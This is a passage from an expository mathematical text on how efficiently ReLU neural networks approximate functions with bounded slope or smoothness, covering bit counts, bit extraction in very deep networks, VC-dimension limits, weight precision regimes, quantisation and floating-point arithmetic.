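The network has at most 2/ε edges, no weight larger than 2, and an error of at most ε. The error therefore falls like 1/M, so the effective rate is at least 1. By the theorem, the rate is also at most 1, so the slope class is optimally representable by ReLU networks, and a single hidden layer is enough.

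The general encoding takes much more memory than the zigzag code. At ε = 0.01, all the weights and biases that any zigzag needs come from a list of 154 numbers, so 8 bits per weight are enough. The network for a zigzag that turns at every grid point has 200 edges and 102 nodes, including the input and output. Writing it down with the recipe above takes 5,370 bits, about 50 times as many as the 107 bits of the zigzag code.

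The network string gets longer relative to the zigzag code as the error ε shrinks. The string takes about 54 bits per grid cell at ε = 0.01 and about 131 at ε = 10⁻⁶, while the zigzag code takes about one bit per cell at either error. The bits per cell grow because each neuron has a number that identifies it in the wiring and a bias that places it on the grid, and telling 1/ε grid points apart takes log₂(1/ε) bits. The string therefore has on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) bits, while the code length of the class is of order 1/ε.

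None of this position information depends on f, so the encoder and decoder can use a hidden layer fixed in advance. Only the starting height, the initial slope and the numbers c_k then need to be encoded. Each c_k can take three values but needs only one bit, which records whether the zigzag turns at that grid point. The direction of the turn needs no extra bit because upward and downward turns alternate.

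The general encoding also wastes bits recording the order in which the hidden nodes are listed. The 100 nodes can be listed in 100! orders, each giving a different string for the same function, so the order accounts for about 525 of the 5,370 bits.

### What sparse wiring costs

A *fully connected* network has an edge from every node to every node in the next layer. Once its layer sizes are known, the place of each weight in the file shows which edge it belongs to, and there is no wiring to store. Ou and Bölcskei prove that if the weights come from a list A, all the fully connected networks of width at most W and depth at most L can be numbered with at most

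$$5W^2L\,\log_2|A|$$

bits. If at most s of the weights and biases are nonzero, but they can be anywhere, the corresponding bound is

$$5s\,\big(\log_2(L(W+1))+\log_2|A|\big).$$

The extra logarithm pays for the addresses of the nonzero weights.

How much an address costs depends on how sparse the network is. Choosing which pN of N possible positions to fill takes about N·H(p) bits, where

$$H(p)=p\log_2\tfrac1p+(1-p)\log_2\tfrac1{1-p}.$$

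The table compares a sparse network with a full one that has the same layers, counting 16 bits for each weight kept.

| Share of weights that are nonzero | Address bits per nonzero weight | Reduction in the number of weights | Reduction in total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 4.7 | 10 times | 7.7 times |
| 1% | 8.1 | 100 times | 66 times |
| 0.1% | 11.4 | 1,000 times | about 580 times |

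Counting edges makes sparsity look better than it is, and the difference grows as the network gets sparser or its weights get coarser. A full network in which every weight is 1 or −1 takes one bit per position. If we remove half of the weights and record which ones are left, the size increases to 1.5 bits per position.

Addresses add bits only if the wiring differs from function to function. A sparse pattern fixed in advance, like the hidden layer of the zigzag network, needs no address bits. Addresses never affect the exponent in the theorem, because each weight already takes on the order of log(1/ε) bits, and an address in a network whose size is a power of 1/ε takes the same order.

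### One function at a time

The limit concerns the worst function in the class. At each error where the limit applies, some function needs many edges, but the theorem does not identify that function, which can differ from one error to the next. The bit count gives no lower bound for a single fixed function, because a code for one function needs no bits.

Some functions in a class can be far easier than the class as a whole. An example is x²/2, which has slope at most 1 on [0,1]. Elbrächter and colleagues approximate the square with the tent function g that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Composing g with itself s times gives a sawtooth g_s with 2^(s−1) teeth, and

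$$x^2=x-\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}\frac{g_s(x)}{4^s}\qquad\text{on }[0,1].$$

Each additional term makes the error four times smaller and requires only one more layer, with three nodes for the next sawtooth and one for the running total. After nine terms, the error for x²/2 is below one millionth. The network has 112 edges, and its weights take fewer than 40 different values. At the same error, with 16 bits per weight, some other function in the slope class needs at least 4,096 edges.

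The theorem also concerns the limit as ε tends to zero, so it gives a growth rate but no number of edges for any particular error. Finding such a number requires going back to the code length and the string, as in the example with 4,096 edges. And because the exponent ignores logarithms, it is the same for a construction with 1/ε edges as for one with (1/ε) log²(1/ε) edges, even though the second is about 400 times as large at an error of one millionth.

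The conditions on weights and depth matter more, because without them the conclusion can fail. If the weights can grow faster than every polynomial in M, the rounding lemma no longer applies, and a single weight may contain more information than the string can hold. Even if the weights stay small, when the number of layers grows in proportion to M, rounding safely can take on the order of M log M bits per weight. The network may then hold about M² log M bits, and the counting argument only limits the rate to 2γ\*.

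## Why can very deep networks use fewer weights than the bound suggests?

The theorem that limits the effective rate of networks to γ\* assumes a fixed depth. Without that assumption, ReLU networks can improve the exponent by up to a factor of two.

The standard setting is a Hölder ball, the class of functions with smoothness r on the d-dimensional unit cube. For r up to 1, smoothness r means that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|^r, so r = 1 gives the slope class. For larger r, let k be the largest whole number below r. The derivatives of f up to order k must then stay between −1 and 1, and those of order k must satisfy the same condition with exponent r − k. In the maximum norm, the code length of a Hölder ball is of order ε^(−d/r), so the optimal exponent is r/d.

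Networks of moderate depth with M weights reach an error of order M^(−r/d), as expected from the theorem. But Yarotsky proved in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) that ReLU networks whose depth grows in proportion to M reach M^(−2r/d) for r up to 1. At this faster rate, halving the error for functions of ten variables with slope at most 1 takes 32 times as many weights instead of 1,024. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended the faster rate to every r in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (2019), and Jonathan Siegel extended it to Sobolev and Besov classes in 2023.

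Shen, Yang and Zhang, in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021), treated width w and depth L separately. For r up to 1, they obtained an error of order (w²L² log w)^(−r/d). Apart from the logarithm, doubling the depth reduces the error as much as doubling the width. But a fully connected network has about w²L weights, so doubling the depth doubles their number, while doubling the width quadruples it.

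Any code for the class needs ε^(−d/r) bits, but these networks have far fewer weights than that. Each weight must therefore hold many bits, and the network needs a way to extract them.

### Reading digits out of a weight

*Bit extraction* reads a number's binary digits one at a time. Doubling a binary number such as 0.1011 (11/16) moves the point one place to the right, so the first digit after the point is 1 exactly when the doubled number is at least 1. We record that digit, subtract it from the doubled number, and repeat with the remainder.

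| Step | Number | Doubled | Digit | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1011 | 1.011 | 1 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

A ReLU network can double and subtract exactly. Comparing with 1 is harder because it calls for a jump, and ReLU networks compute continuous functions. A steep ramp serves instead. If y is the doubled number, the ramp

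$$8\rho\!\left(y-\tfrac78\right)-8\rho(y-1)$$

is 0 up to 7/8 and 1 from 1 onwards. In the table y is always a multiple of 1/8, so it never falls on the sloping part, and the ramp gives the correct digit every time. With m digits the ramp needs a slope of 2^(m−1), so the weights grow exponentially with the number of digits stored. (Ou and colleagues have a version of bit extraction that keeps every weight at or below 1.)

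Extracting each digit takes a fixed number of layers and weights, so extracting m digits takes on the order of m weights. This saves no weights for a single stored number, but the network can use the same extraction layers for many stored numbers. Suppose it stores m numbers with m digits each, and its first layers select the number needed for the input x. Then about m weights for storage and about m more for extraction give access to m² bits.

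### Corrections to a coarse approximation

For example, for the slope class in one variable, the zigzag network with one hidden layer has up to two million edges at an error of one millionth.

We group the zigzag's million cells into 1,000 patches of 1,000 cells. For each patch we store two numbers: the height h of the zigzag at the patch's left end, and a binary number with 1,000 digits, one per cell, where 1 means the zigzag rises and 0 means it falls. The heights alone give a coarse approximation with an error of about 1/1,000, and the digits correct it.

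Let u be the distance from the left end of the patch to x, measured in cells. The height of the zigzag at x is

$$g(x)=h+\varepsilon\sum_{k=1}^{1000}(2b_k-1)\,v_k,\qquad v_k=\min\{\max\{u-k+1,\,0\},\,1\},$$

where b_k is the k-th digit and v_k is the fraction of cell k that lies to the left of x. The v_k add up to u, so only the products b_k v_k require any extraction. ReLU networks cannot multiply exactly in general, but b_k is either 0 or 1, and in that case the product equals ρ(b_k + v_k − 1).

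Extracting one digit and adding its product to a running total takes two layers with 16 edges, so a thousand digits take 16,000 edges. The layers that find h, u and the binary number from x add about 8,000 more, for a total of about 24,000 edges in about 2,000 layers. The steepest ramp has a slope of 2⁹⁹⁹, or about 5 × 10³⁰⁰.

The output is still wrong on a thin strip at each boundary between patches, because the stored numbers should jump there but a continuous function can only pass quickly from one value to the next. The usual remedy is to run three copies of the network, one at x and the others slightly to the left and right. At most one of the three points lies in a strip, so the median of the three outputs lies between two correct values. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, does the same in d dimensions with 2d + 1 points, where most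 earlier constructions used 3^d copies. In our example the three copies have about 72,000 edges, about 1/28 as many as the network with one hidden layer.

Yarotsky's construction works in any dimension and starts from a better coarse fit. It interpolates f linearly between the points of a coarse grid, then stores the difference between f and the interpolation on a finer grid. The stored values are multiples of a small step, which Yarotsky chooses so that neighbouring values differ by −1, 0 or 1 steps. A single base-3 number then records all the changes between neighbours in a patch.

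For r above 1 this is not accurate enough. Take r = 2 in one variable and a fine grid with spacing s. The error should be of order s², but neighbouring values of f can differ by order s, so recording each difference to the required accuracy would take about log₂(1/s) bits. Because f is smooth, a straight line through two neighbouring grid values predicts the next value to within order s², and a bounded number of digits is enough to correct the prediction. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk apply this idea to Taylor coefficients, using the coefficients at one grid point to predict those at the next, up to a correction from a short fixed list. Nagler stores higher-order differences of the coefficients, with one digit for each.

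### Why the gain stops at a factor of two

Larger patches would mean fewer stored numbers. With 100 patches of 10,000 cells, the example would store only 100 binary numbers, but extracting 10,000 digits takes on the order of 10,000 steps, and those steps have weights too. The total number of weights is smallest when the number of patches is about equal to the number of digits in each, which gives the doubled rate.

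That argument concerns only one construction. To prove that no other ReLU network does better, we need a measure of what an architecture can do when its weights are real numbers with unlimited digits. An architecture *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points plus or minus, some choice of weights makes the output positive at the plus points and negative at the minus points. The *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the architecture shatters. For example, the functions ax + b shatter two points on a line but not three, because ax + b cannot be positive at the outer two and negative at the middle one.

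Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved in 1995 that a ReLU network with M weights has a VC dimension of at most order M². A later bound by Peter Bartlett, Nick Harvey, Christopher Liaw and Abbas Mehrabian takes the depth L into account and is of order ML log M. Both rest on the fact that, as long as no ReLU switches between its zero and nonzero parts, the output at a given point is a polynomial in the weights, with a degree no higher than the number of layers. Polynomials of limited degree in M variables can produce only a limited number of sign patterns. (Bit extraction itself began in this area. Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir used it in 1998 to show that deep networks can have a large VC dimension.)

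The 49 tents from the packing argument, each slightly higher than 0.01, connect this to approximation. If an architecture can approximate every up-and-down combination of them to within 0.01, its output has the correct sign at each of the 49 peaks, so it shatters them. In general, a class with smoothness r contains on the order of ε^(−d/r) such bumps. Therefore

$$c\,\varepsilon^{-d/r}\le \text{VC dimension}\le C M^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\ge c'M^{-2r/d}.$$

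The code-length lower bound requires finitely many bits per weight, but this one does not. A ReLU network with M weights cannot make independent choices at more than about M² points, however many digits the weights have.

The limit of 2r/d applies to every activation function with finitely many polynomial pieces. For the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the best VC bound that Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk had was of order M⁴, which only excludes rates above 4r/d. They could also exclude rates between 2r/d and 4r/d if the weights do not grow too fast, but did not know whether such rates are possible otherwise. The limit disappears with an activation function designed to store data, and *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) puts almost all the information about f into one integer.

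### The phase diagram

Patches of intermediate size give rates between r/d and 2r/d, where a rate p means an error of order M^(−p). Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk worked out which rates ReLU networks can reach and how deep the networks must be to reach them. They call the result a phase diagram because rates above r/d require a different kind of network.

| Rate p | Depth | How the weights depend on f |
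|---|---|---|
| r/d | Order log M is enough | Can be continuous |
| Above r/d, up to 2r/d | Order M^(pd/r − 1) | Must be discontinuous |
| Above 2r/d | Impossible at any depth | |

The VC bound with depth shows that the depth in the middle row is necessary up to a logarithmic factor. If the error is M^(−p), the number of bumps is of order M^(pd/r), and this cannot exceed the order of ML log M. A network of fixed depth therefore cannot have a rate above r/d. Its error can still improve by a power of log M, as in Nagler's fixed-depth networks, which reach an error of order (M log M)^(−r/d) by storing about log M digits per weight.

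For the slope class in one variable at an error of one millionth, the diagram gives these orders of magnitude, leaving out constant factors:

| Rate p | Stored numbers | Digits in each | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | Constant |
| 3/2 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk show that an ordinary fully connected network of width 2d + 10 reaches the fastest rate up to a logarithmic factor. The width does not depend on r, so the same network shape works for rough and smooth functions, and only the weights differ.

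### Why the weights have to jump

The zigzag shows where the discontinuity comes from. Suppose f is constant on a patch and exactly level with the zigzag at the patch's left end. The zigzag then rises first and alternates between falling and rising, so the stored number is 0.101010..., or about 2/3. If we lower f even slightly, the zigzag falls first and the stored number becomes 0.010101..., or about 1/3.

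Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that if a method's M parameters depend continuously on f, its worst error over the class is at least of order M^(−r/d), whatever formula turns the parameters into a function. A rate better than r/d therefore requires parameters that jump as f varies.

The proof relies on the Borsuk-Ulam theorem: a continuous map from the surface of a ball in M + 1 dimensions to lists of M numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. The proof considers combinations of M + 1 bumps placed side by side, with coefficients between −1 and 1 and at least one coefficient equal to 1 or −1. These combinations form the surface of a cube, to which the theorem also applies. A continuous choice of M parameters must therefore assign the same parameters to some combination f and to its opposite, −f. Both get the same approximation, so for one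 of them the error is at least the height of a bump, which is of order M^(−r/d).

For the slope class, the bumps are tents of height 1/(2(M + 1)). At an error of one millionth, any method whose parameters depend continuously on f needs at least 499,999 parameters. The bit-extraction network above has about 90,000, counting biases, so its weights cannot depend continuously on f. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk suspect that this discontinuity makes such networks hard to find with the usual gradient-based training.

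### Stable parameters bring the entropy limit back

Continuity is a mild condition, since a continuous map can still be extremely sensitive to changes in its input. In *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (2020), Albert Cohen, DeVore, Guergana Petrova and Przemysław Wojtaszczyk require both the map from functions to parameters and the map from parameters back to functions to be Lipschitz with a fixed constant. The *stable manifold width* of a class is the smallest worst-case error that M parameters allow under this condition, and they prove inequalities between these widths and the entropy of the class. In *Lipschitz widths* (2021), Petrova and Wojtaszczyk keep the requirement only for the map from parameters to functions.

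That second map is the one that matters for counting bits. Suppose that the parameters are between −1 and 1, and that changing each of them by at most t changes the function by at most Λt. If we round every parameter to one of about Λ/ε evenly spaced values, the function changes by at most ε. The M parameters then amount to a code with about

$$M\log_2(\Lambda/\varepsilon)$$

bits. If Λ is fixed, or grows only like a power of M, this is on the order of M log M bits at the errors in question, and the rate per parameter cannot exceed the optimal exponent r/d.

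Bit extraction avoids this limit because its Λ is enormous. Changing the last of m binary digits moves the stored number by 2^(−m), but it turns a rise of the zigzag into a fall. With about M digits in each number, Λ is roughly 2^M and the formula gives M² bits, which is enough for the doubled rate.

### Counting the bits

At the fastest rate, the network has about ε^(−d/(2r)) stored numbers, with about as many bits in each. Altogether that is

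$$\varepsilon^{-d/(2r)}\cdot\varepsilon^{-d/(2r)}=\varepsilon^{-d/r}$$

bits, the same order as the metric entropy of the class. At an intermediate rate p there are ε^(−1/p) numbers with ε^(−(d/r − 1/p)) bits each, and the product is again ε^(−d/r). In the zigzag example, 1,000 numbers with 1,000 digits each hold a million bits, just as the zigzag code does, and the 1,000 heights add only about 20,000. So very deep networks save weights but hardly any bits. What they can save is a logarithmic factor, because, as Cheng and colleagues note, shallow ReLU networks usually take about ε^(−d/r) weights with on the order of log(1/ε) bits each.

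Mao and Xu compare deep networks with the entropy in the same way but arrive at a worse figure. They take networks of constant width that reach the doubled rate, with weights as large as 2^(Cn) at depth n. To see how precisely one has to store the weights, they bound Λ by assuming that every layer magnifies a rounding error as much as the largest allowed weights could. With n layers the bound on Λ is of order 2^(C′n²), for another constant C′. Each of the M weights then gets on the order of M² bits, so the total B is of order M³, and

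$$M^{-2r/d}\quad\text{becomes}\quad B^{-2r/(3d)} .$$

The entropy would allow B^(−r/d). For the slope class at an error of one millionth, the difference is between a billion bits and a million, leaving out constants. (Mao and Xu state the doubled rate for Sobolev classes and credit it to Shen, Yang and Zhang, whose theorem covers Hölder classes with r up to 1. For Sobolev classes the result is Siegel's.)

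This loss comes from the way Mao and Xu count, so it doesn't show that very deep networks use bits less efficiently than polynomials, for which the loss is only a logarithm. Mao and Xu say that the bound on the weights need not be sharp and that a more refined construction might improve the rate.

Their total is about right for the set of all networks with such large weights. Nagler gives the metric entropy of that set as order w²L³ log w, which is order M³ when the width is constant. But most of those bits don't improve the approximation. If all M³ did, the code-length limit would permit a rate of 3r/d, which the VC bound rules out. The bit-extraction construction uses only a small part of the set. Its extraction layers are the same for every f, so they can be built into the encoder and decoder in advance, and the code word needs to contain only the stored numbers. These take on the order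 of M² bits, which gives an error of order B^(−r/d).

Constructions with small weights reach the same total even if one stores every weight. When the width is constant and no weight exceeds 1, the rounding formula of Ou and Bölcskei requires a number of digits proportional to the depth, or about M digits for each of M weights. Nagler proves that networks with weights of this size still reach the doubled rate for every r, so their error is also of order B^(−r/d). Nagler's theorem covers Hölder balls in the maximum norm, while Mao and Xu work with Sobolev balls in L², so it does not directly replace their result. But the extra factor of M in their count has the same origin in both settings.

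However the bits are counted, a family of networks that approximates the class needs at least as many as the entropy, because the family is a code for the class. For weights of bounded size, Nagler shows that the best possible error is (w²L² log w)^(−r/d) up to a constant factor, for every combination of width and depth. For weights of unlimited size, a small gap remains when the width grows but the depth grows faster than every power of the width. In that case the known VC bounds leave room for an improvement by a logarithmic factor, and it is not known whether huge weights can achieve it.

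## How precise should each weight be?

Very deep networks can store the same number of bits in fewer weights. Ou and colleagues work out, up to constant factors, how to divide a given number of bits between the number of weights and the digits in each one. Their result covers ReLU networks that approximate functions on [0,1] with slope at most 1.

The analysis covers all fully connected networks of width at most W and depth at most L. Each weight has a sign, two binary digits before the binary point and b digits after it, so it takes b + 3 bits. The number b is the network's *precision*. The error is the maximum-norm distance between the hardest function in the function class and the network nearest to it.

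### Three limits on the error

There are at most 2^(20W²Lb) such networks, so 20W²Lb bits of memory are enough to specify one. Any code that describes the slope class to within error ε needs on the order of 1/ε bits, so the networks' error must be at least on the order of 1/(W²Lb).

The VC dimension argument sets a second limit on accuracy. For a network of width W and depth L, the error is at least of order 1/(W²L²(log W + log L)), even if the weights have unlimited precision.

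The last limit comes from the numbers a network can output. At x = 1, the first layer produces multiples of 2^(−b). The next layer multiplies these by weights that are also multiples of 2^(−b), which gives multiples of 2^(−2b). After L layers, the output is a multiple of 2^(−Lb). The constant function with value ½·2^(−Lb) belongs to the class and lies halfway between two possible outputs, so the error is at least ½·2^(−Lb). Extra width doesn't help, because adding multiples of a number gives another multiple of it. For example, with b = 1 and two layers, a network of any width misses the constant 1/8 by at least 1/8.

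Together, the three limits give

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ c\,\max\left\{2^{-Lb},\ \frac{1}{W^2Lb},\ \frac{1}{W^2L^2(\log W+\log L)}\right\}.$$

A network with W = 1,024 and L = 8 has about 8.4 million weights by Ou and colleagues' count of W²L. The table shows the three limits for this network with all constants set to 1.

| Precision b | Total bits | Resolution limit | Memory limit | VC limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
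| 1 | 34 million | 4 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 42 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 | 92 million | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 32 | 294 million | below 10⁻⁷⁰ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 256 | 2.2 billion | below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Only the largest entry in each row matters. Going from one digit to two makes that entry 256 times smaller and takes only 25% more bits. Going from 8 digits to 32 makes it four times smaller but takes about three times as many bits. Beyond about 100 digits, the VC limit is the largest entry, and further digits don't reduce it.

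### The three regimes

Ou and colleagues also construct networks that come close to these limits. Their main theorem divides the values of b into three regimes, with two constants c₁ and c₂ that don't depend on W, L or b.

| Regime | Precision b | Error is at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Under-quantisation | below c₁ log W / L | α^(−Lb), for some α > 1 |
| Proper quantisation | from c₁ log W / L up to c₂ L log W | 1/(W²Lb) |
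| Over-quantisation | c₂ L log W or more | 1/(W²L² log W) |

In the example, log W / L is 1.25 and L log W is 80. The under-quantisation regime is empty when the depth is more than a constant times log W, because even one digit per weight is already outside it.

These results describe growth rates, and some constants in the proof are enormous. The proof takes c₂ = 12, but c₁ is at least 738,048, and the theorem covers only networks whose width and depth both exceed four trillion. The base α is less than 1.000002, so in the under-quantisation regime the upper and lower bounds are both exponential but otherwise don't match. The only size requirement for the three lower limits is L ≥ 2.

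### Why small weights save memory

In the over-quantisation regime, the upper bound comes from a theorem that networks with real weights no larger than 1 reach an error of order 1/(W²L² log W). Shen, Yang and Zhang had already obtained this rate, but with weights at least as large as W^(kL) for some constant k.

By the worst-case rounding formula, weights of that size need on the order of L² log W digits each, or W²L³ log W bits in total. For weights up to 1, 12L log W digits each are enough. The total is then of order W²L² log W bits, which matches the code length of the class at that error.

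Earlier constructions have large weights because bit extraction uses steep ramps. The ramps must be steep because binary numbers with different first digits, such as 0.1000 and 0.0111, can be very close together. Ou and colleagues store the same zeros and ones as digits in base 3. A number that starts with 0 is then at most 1/6 and one that starts with 1 is at least 1/3, so a ramp of slope 9 works for any number of digits. Their network reads several digits at a time, which still requires weights as large as a power of W. Extra layers bring these weights down to 1, since a layer can add up W/2 copies of a number to multiply it by W/2.

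### Trading depth for precision

A deeper network with less precise weights can compute exactly the same function as a network with more precise ones. If the original network has width W, depth L and weights with kb digits after the point, Ou and colleagues build the new one with width 16W, depth (k + 2)L and weights with b digits after the point.

Suppose a weight is 0.10110110 in binary (0.7109375 in decimal), and we want to multiply x by it using only weights with two binary digits after the point. We split it into the blocks 0.10, 0.11, 0.01 and 0.10, and work from the last block to the first. At each step we multiply the running total by 0.01 (a quarter) and add the next block times x.

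| Block | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5x | 0.5x |
| 0.01 | ¼ · 0.5x + 0.25x | 0.375x |
| 0.11 | ¼ · 0.375x + 0.75x | 0.84375x |
| 0.10 | ¼ · 0.84375x + 0.5x | 0.7109375x |

Each step is one layer, and the network carries x through unchanged. It can treat all the weights of a layer at once. Positive and negative parts go through separate nodes so the ReLU discards nothing, and a final layer subtracts the negative parts from the positive ones. Ou and colleagues compare this to sigma-delta conversion, in which an analogue-to-digital converter takes many coarse samples instead of a few fine ones.

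The exchange preserves the growth rate of the total memory, but it raises the bound on the number of bits by a factor of 256(k + 2)/k, which is 384 for k = 4. So it is useful when a circuit can't store high-precision weights, but it doesn't make the stored network smaller.

It also explains the error in the proper-quantisation regime. We start with a network of depth L′ whose weights have 12L′ log W digits, and whose error is of order 1/(W²L′² log W). Cutting the precision to b digits multiplies the depth by about 12L′ log W / b, so the new depth is

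$$L\approx\frac{12\,L'^2\log W}{b},\qquad\text{and the error is of order}\qquad \frac{1}{W^2L'^2\log W}\approx\frac{12}{W^2Lb}.$$

This requires L′ to be at least a constant, and therefore Lb to be at least of order log W. When Lb is smaller, the construction uses only about 2^(Lb/c₁) of the available nodes per layer. The error falls as the inverse square of that number, and so exponentially in Lb.

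### Redundancy and memory-optimality

To measure wasted memory, Ou and colleagues take a finite set G of approximating functions, such as all those that networks with a given W, L and b can compute. If ε is its worst error over the class, its *redundancy* is

$$r=\frac{\lceil\log_2|G|\rceil}{1+\text{minimax code length at error }\varepsilon}.$$

The 1 prevents division by zero when ε is so large that no bits are needed. For the 107-bit zigzag code at ε = 0.01, the minimax code length is at least 49 bits, so the redundancy is at most 107/(49 + 1), or about 2.1. A collection of such sets is *memory-optimal* if the error can get arbitrarily small while the redundancy stays below a fixed bound.

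Networks in the proper-quantisation regime are memory-optimal, meaning that they reach the memory limit up to a constant factor. The proof counts networks by the length of an ordinary file that lists the layer sizes and then every weight, so in this regime the file is at most a constant factor longer than the shortest possible code.

In the other two regimes, the waste can be arbitrarily large. With b = 1, the example network's file is 34 million bits long, but its worst-case error is at least 1/512, an error the zigzag code achieves with 521 bits. In the over-quantisation regime, the file keeps growing with b while the error stays the same.

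Deep networks are memory-optimal over a wider range of precisions. Arranging the same 8.4 million weights in 2,048 layers of width 64 lowers log W / L from 1.25 to 0.003 and raises L log W from 80 to 12,288. Adding layers makes the output finer, which adding width cannot do. It also lowers the VC limit, which is roughly proportional to 1/L for a fixed number of weights. But within the range, the error is of order 1/(W²Lb) for both networks, so at b = 8 the theorem gives the deep network no better rate than the wide one.

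### Rounding a network that already exists

So far we have chosen the coarse weights to suit the function. In practice, people often start with a network that has fine weights and round them. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond*, studied how much this changes the output. They bound the norm of each layer's weight matrix by some r ≥ 1. If rounding moves each weight by at most η, the output changes by at most order

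$$W L^2 r^{L-1}\eta,$$

and for some pairs of networks whose weights differ by η, the change is at least of order Lr^(L−1)η. So if r is greater than 1, no method that rounds each weight separately to an even grid can avoid the growth of digits with depth and still be safe for every such network.

This is a worst case. For trained networks, *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the noise level at which accuracy falls halfway to chance follows a power law in depth, not an exponential.

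Gonon and colleagues ask when rounding preserves an approximation rate. If networks with M weights approximate a class at the rate M^(−γ), a rounding error no larger than that preserves the rate. This takes on the order of log M + L log r bits per weight. For fixed depth and weights of polynomial size, that is order log M, as in the original rounding lemma. They leave open how few bits would suffice.

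For the slope class, the three regimes largely settle how precise each weight should be. When the depth is at least a large enough multiple of log W, one digit after the point (four bits per weight) is enough for an error of order 1/M. The faster rate of 1/(W²L² log W) needs on the order of L log W digits. Choosing low-precision weights from the start can therefore take far fewer bits than rounding high-precision weights.

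### Limits for a whole family of networks

A single network may be easy to quantise or compress, but a method that has to work for every network of a given size faces a counting limit. To find it, Ou and Bölcskei bound the covering number of the networks themselves, from above and below. For width W, depth L and weights between −B and B, with W and L at least 60, the metric entropy of the family is of order

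$$W^2L\left(L\log\big((W+1)B\big)+\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right).$$

Upper bounds of this kind were already known, but the lower bound is new. The two bounds grow at the same rate, though the constant is 30 in the upper bound and about one 92-millionth in the lower.

Suppose we want to approximate every network in the family to within an error of κ < 1/8, using networks of the same width and depth whose weights come from a list of 2^K numbers. Then K must be at least a constant times L log((W+1)B) + log(1/κ), even if we choose the best combination of weights from the list for each network. Rounding each weight separately to an evenly spaced grid is therefore optimal for the whole family, up to a constant factor.

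This is consistent with the four-bit networks above because the proof of the lower bound relies on functions in the family whose values grow exponentially with the depth. A network that computes a function with slope at most 1 can be replaced by one with much less precise weights.

Compression has a similar limit. Smaller networks that reproduce every network in the family exactly need at least a constant fraction of the original W²L weights. If some error is allowed, they can have fewer weights, but then their depth has to increase or the size of their weights has to grow exponentially. Pruning one particular network can still work well, because the limit only concerns the hardest member of the family.

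For networks with a + 1 digits before the point and b after it, the metric entropy is of order

$$W^2L\,\min\left\{a+b,\ L\big(\log(W+1)+a\big)+\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right\},$$

provided that W and L are large enough and L(a + b) is at least a constant times log W. When ε is large, the second term is the smaller one, and the family is about as rich as if its weights were real numbers. When ε is small, the entropy stops growing at order W²L(a + b), the length of the file. Duplicate files for the same function therefore waste at most a constant fraction of the bits.

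The covering numbers also remove log L from the lower bound in the over-quantisation regime, which agrees with Nagler's result for bounded weights. Ou and Bölcskei prove this for weights of at most 1, but their argument also works for weights up to 4, so it applies to all the quantised networks in the three-regime theorem.

### Other activation functions

The memory limit holds for every activation function, but the other two depend on the ReLU. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, design an activation function that avoids both. It joins a triangular wave to an exponential piece, and its slope never exceeds 1. For the slope class in one variable, networks of a fixed depth with width N and B bits per weight have an error of order 1/(N²B), for every N ≥ 5 and B ≥ 2. (They measure error in L^p norms with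 finite p, not in the maximum norm.)

With this activation function, there are no separate regimes of weight precision. Even with B = 2, when every weight is −1, 0 or 1, the error falls like 1/N². By contrast, a fixed-depth ReLU network with those weights can never approximate the constant ½, because it outputs only whole numbers at x = 1. At high precision, more digits always help, because networks with this activation function have infinite VC dimension at any size.

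### When the arithmetic is rounded too

The ReLU results above are for networks with rounded weights but exact arithmetic. In the network with 2,048 layers and b = 1, intermediate results can have about 2,000 digits after the point, and real hardware rounds them at every step. Adding layers so that the weights can be less precise therefore reduces the number of digits stored, but not the number needed during the calculation.

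Computers mostly use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. With these numbers, the order of addition can change the result. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, while adding 1 + 1 to it gives 2,050. The format also limits accuracy, because neighbouring numbers between ½ and 1 are 2^(−11) apart. A network of any size with 16-bit output therefore has an error of at least about 0.00024 on some constant function.

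Approximation theorems for such networks are recent. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a universal approximation theorem for networks that use floating-point numbers and operations throughout. The theorem also covers interval analysis, which verifies networks by tracking ranges of inputs through the layers. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) gives conditions under which networks can compute every function from floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs exactly, whatever the order of addition and with small errors in the activation function. The networks must be able to distinguish different inputs, and the paper proves that a suitable form of this condition is also sufficient under mild assumptions. Some activation functions, including a correctly rounded cosine, do not satisfy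 the condition.

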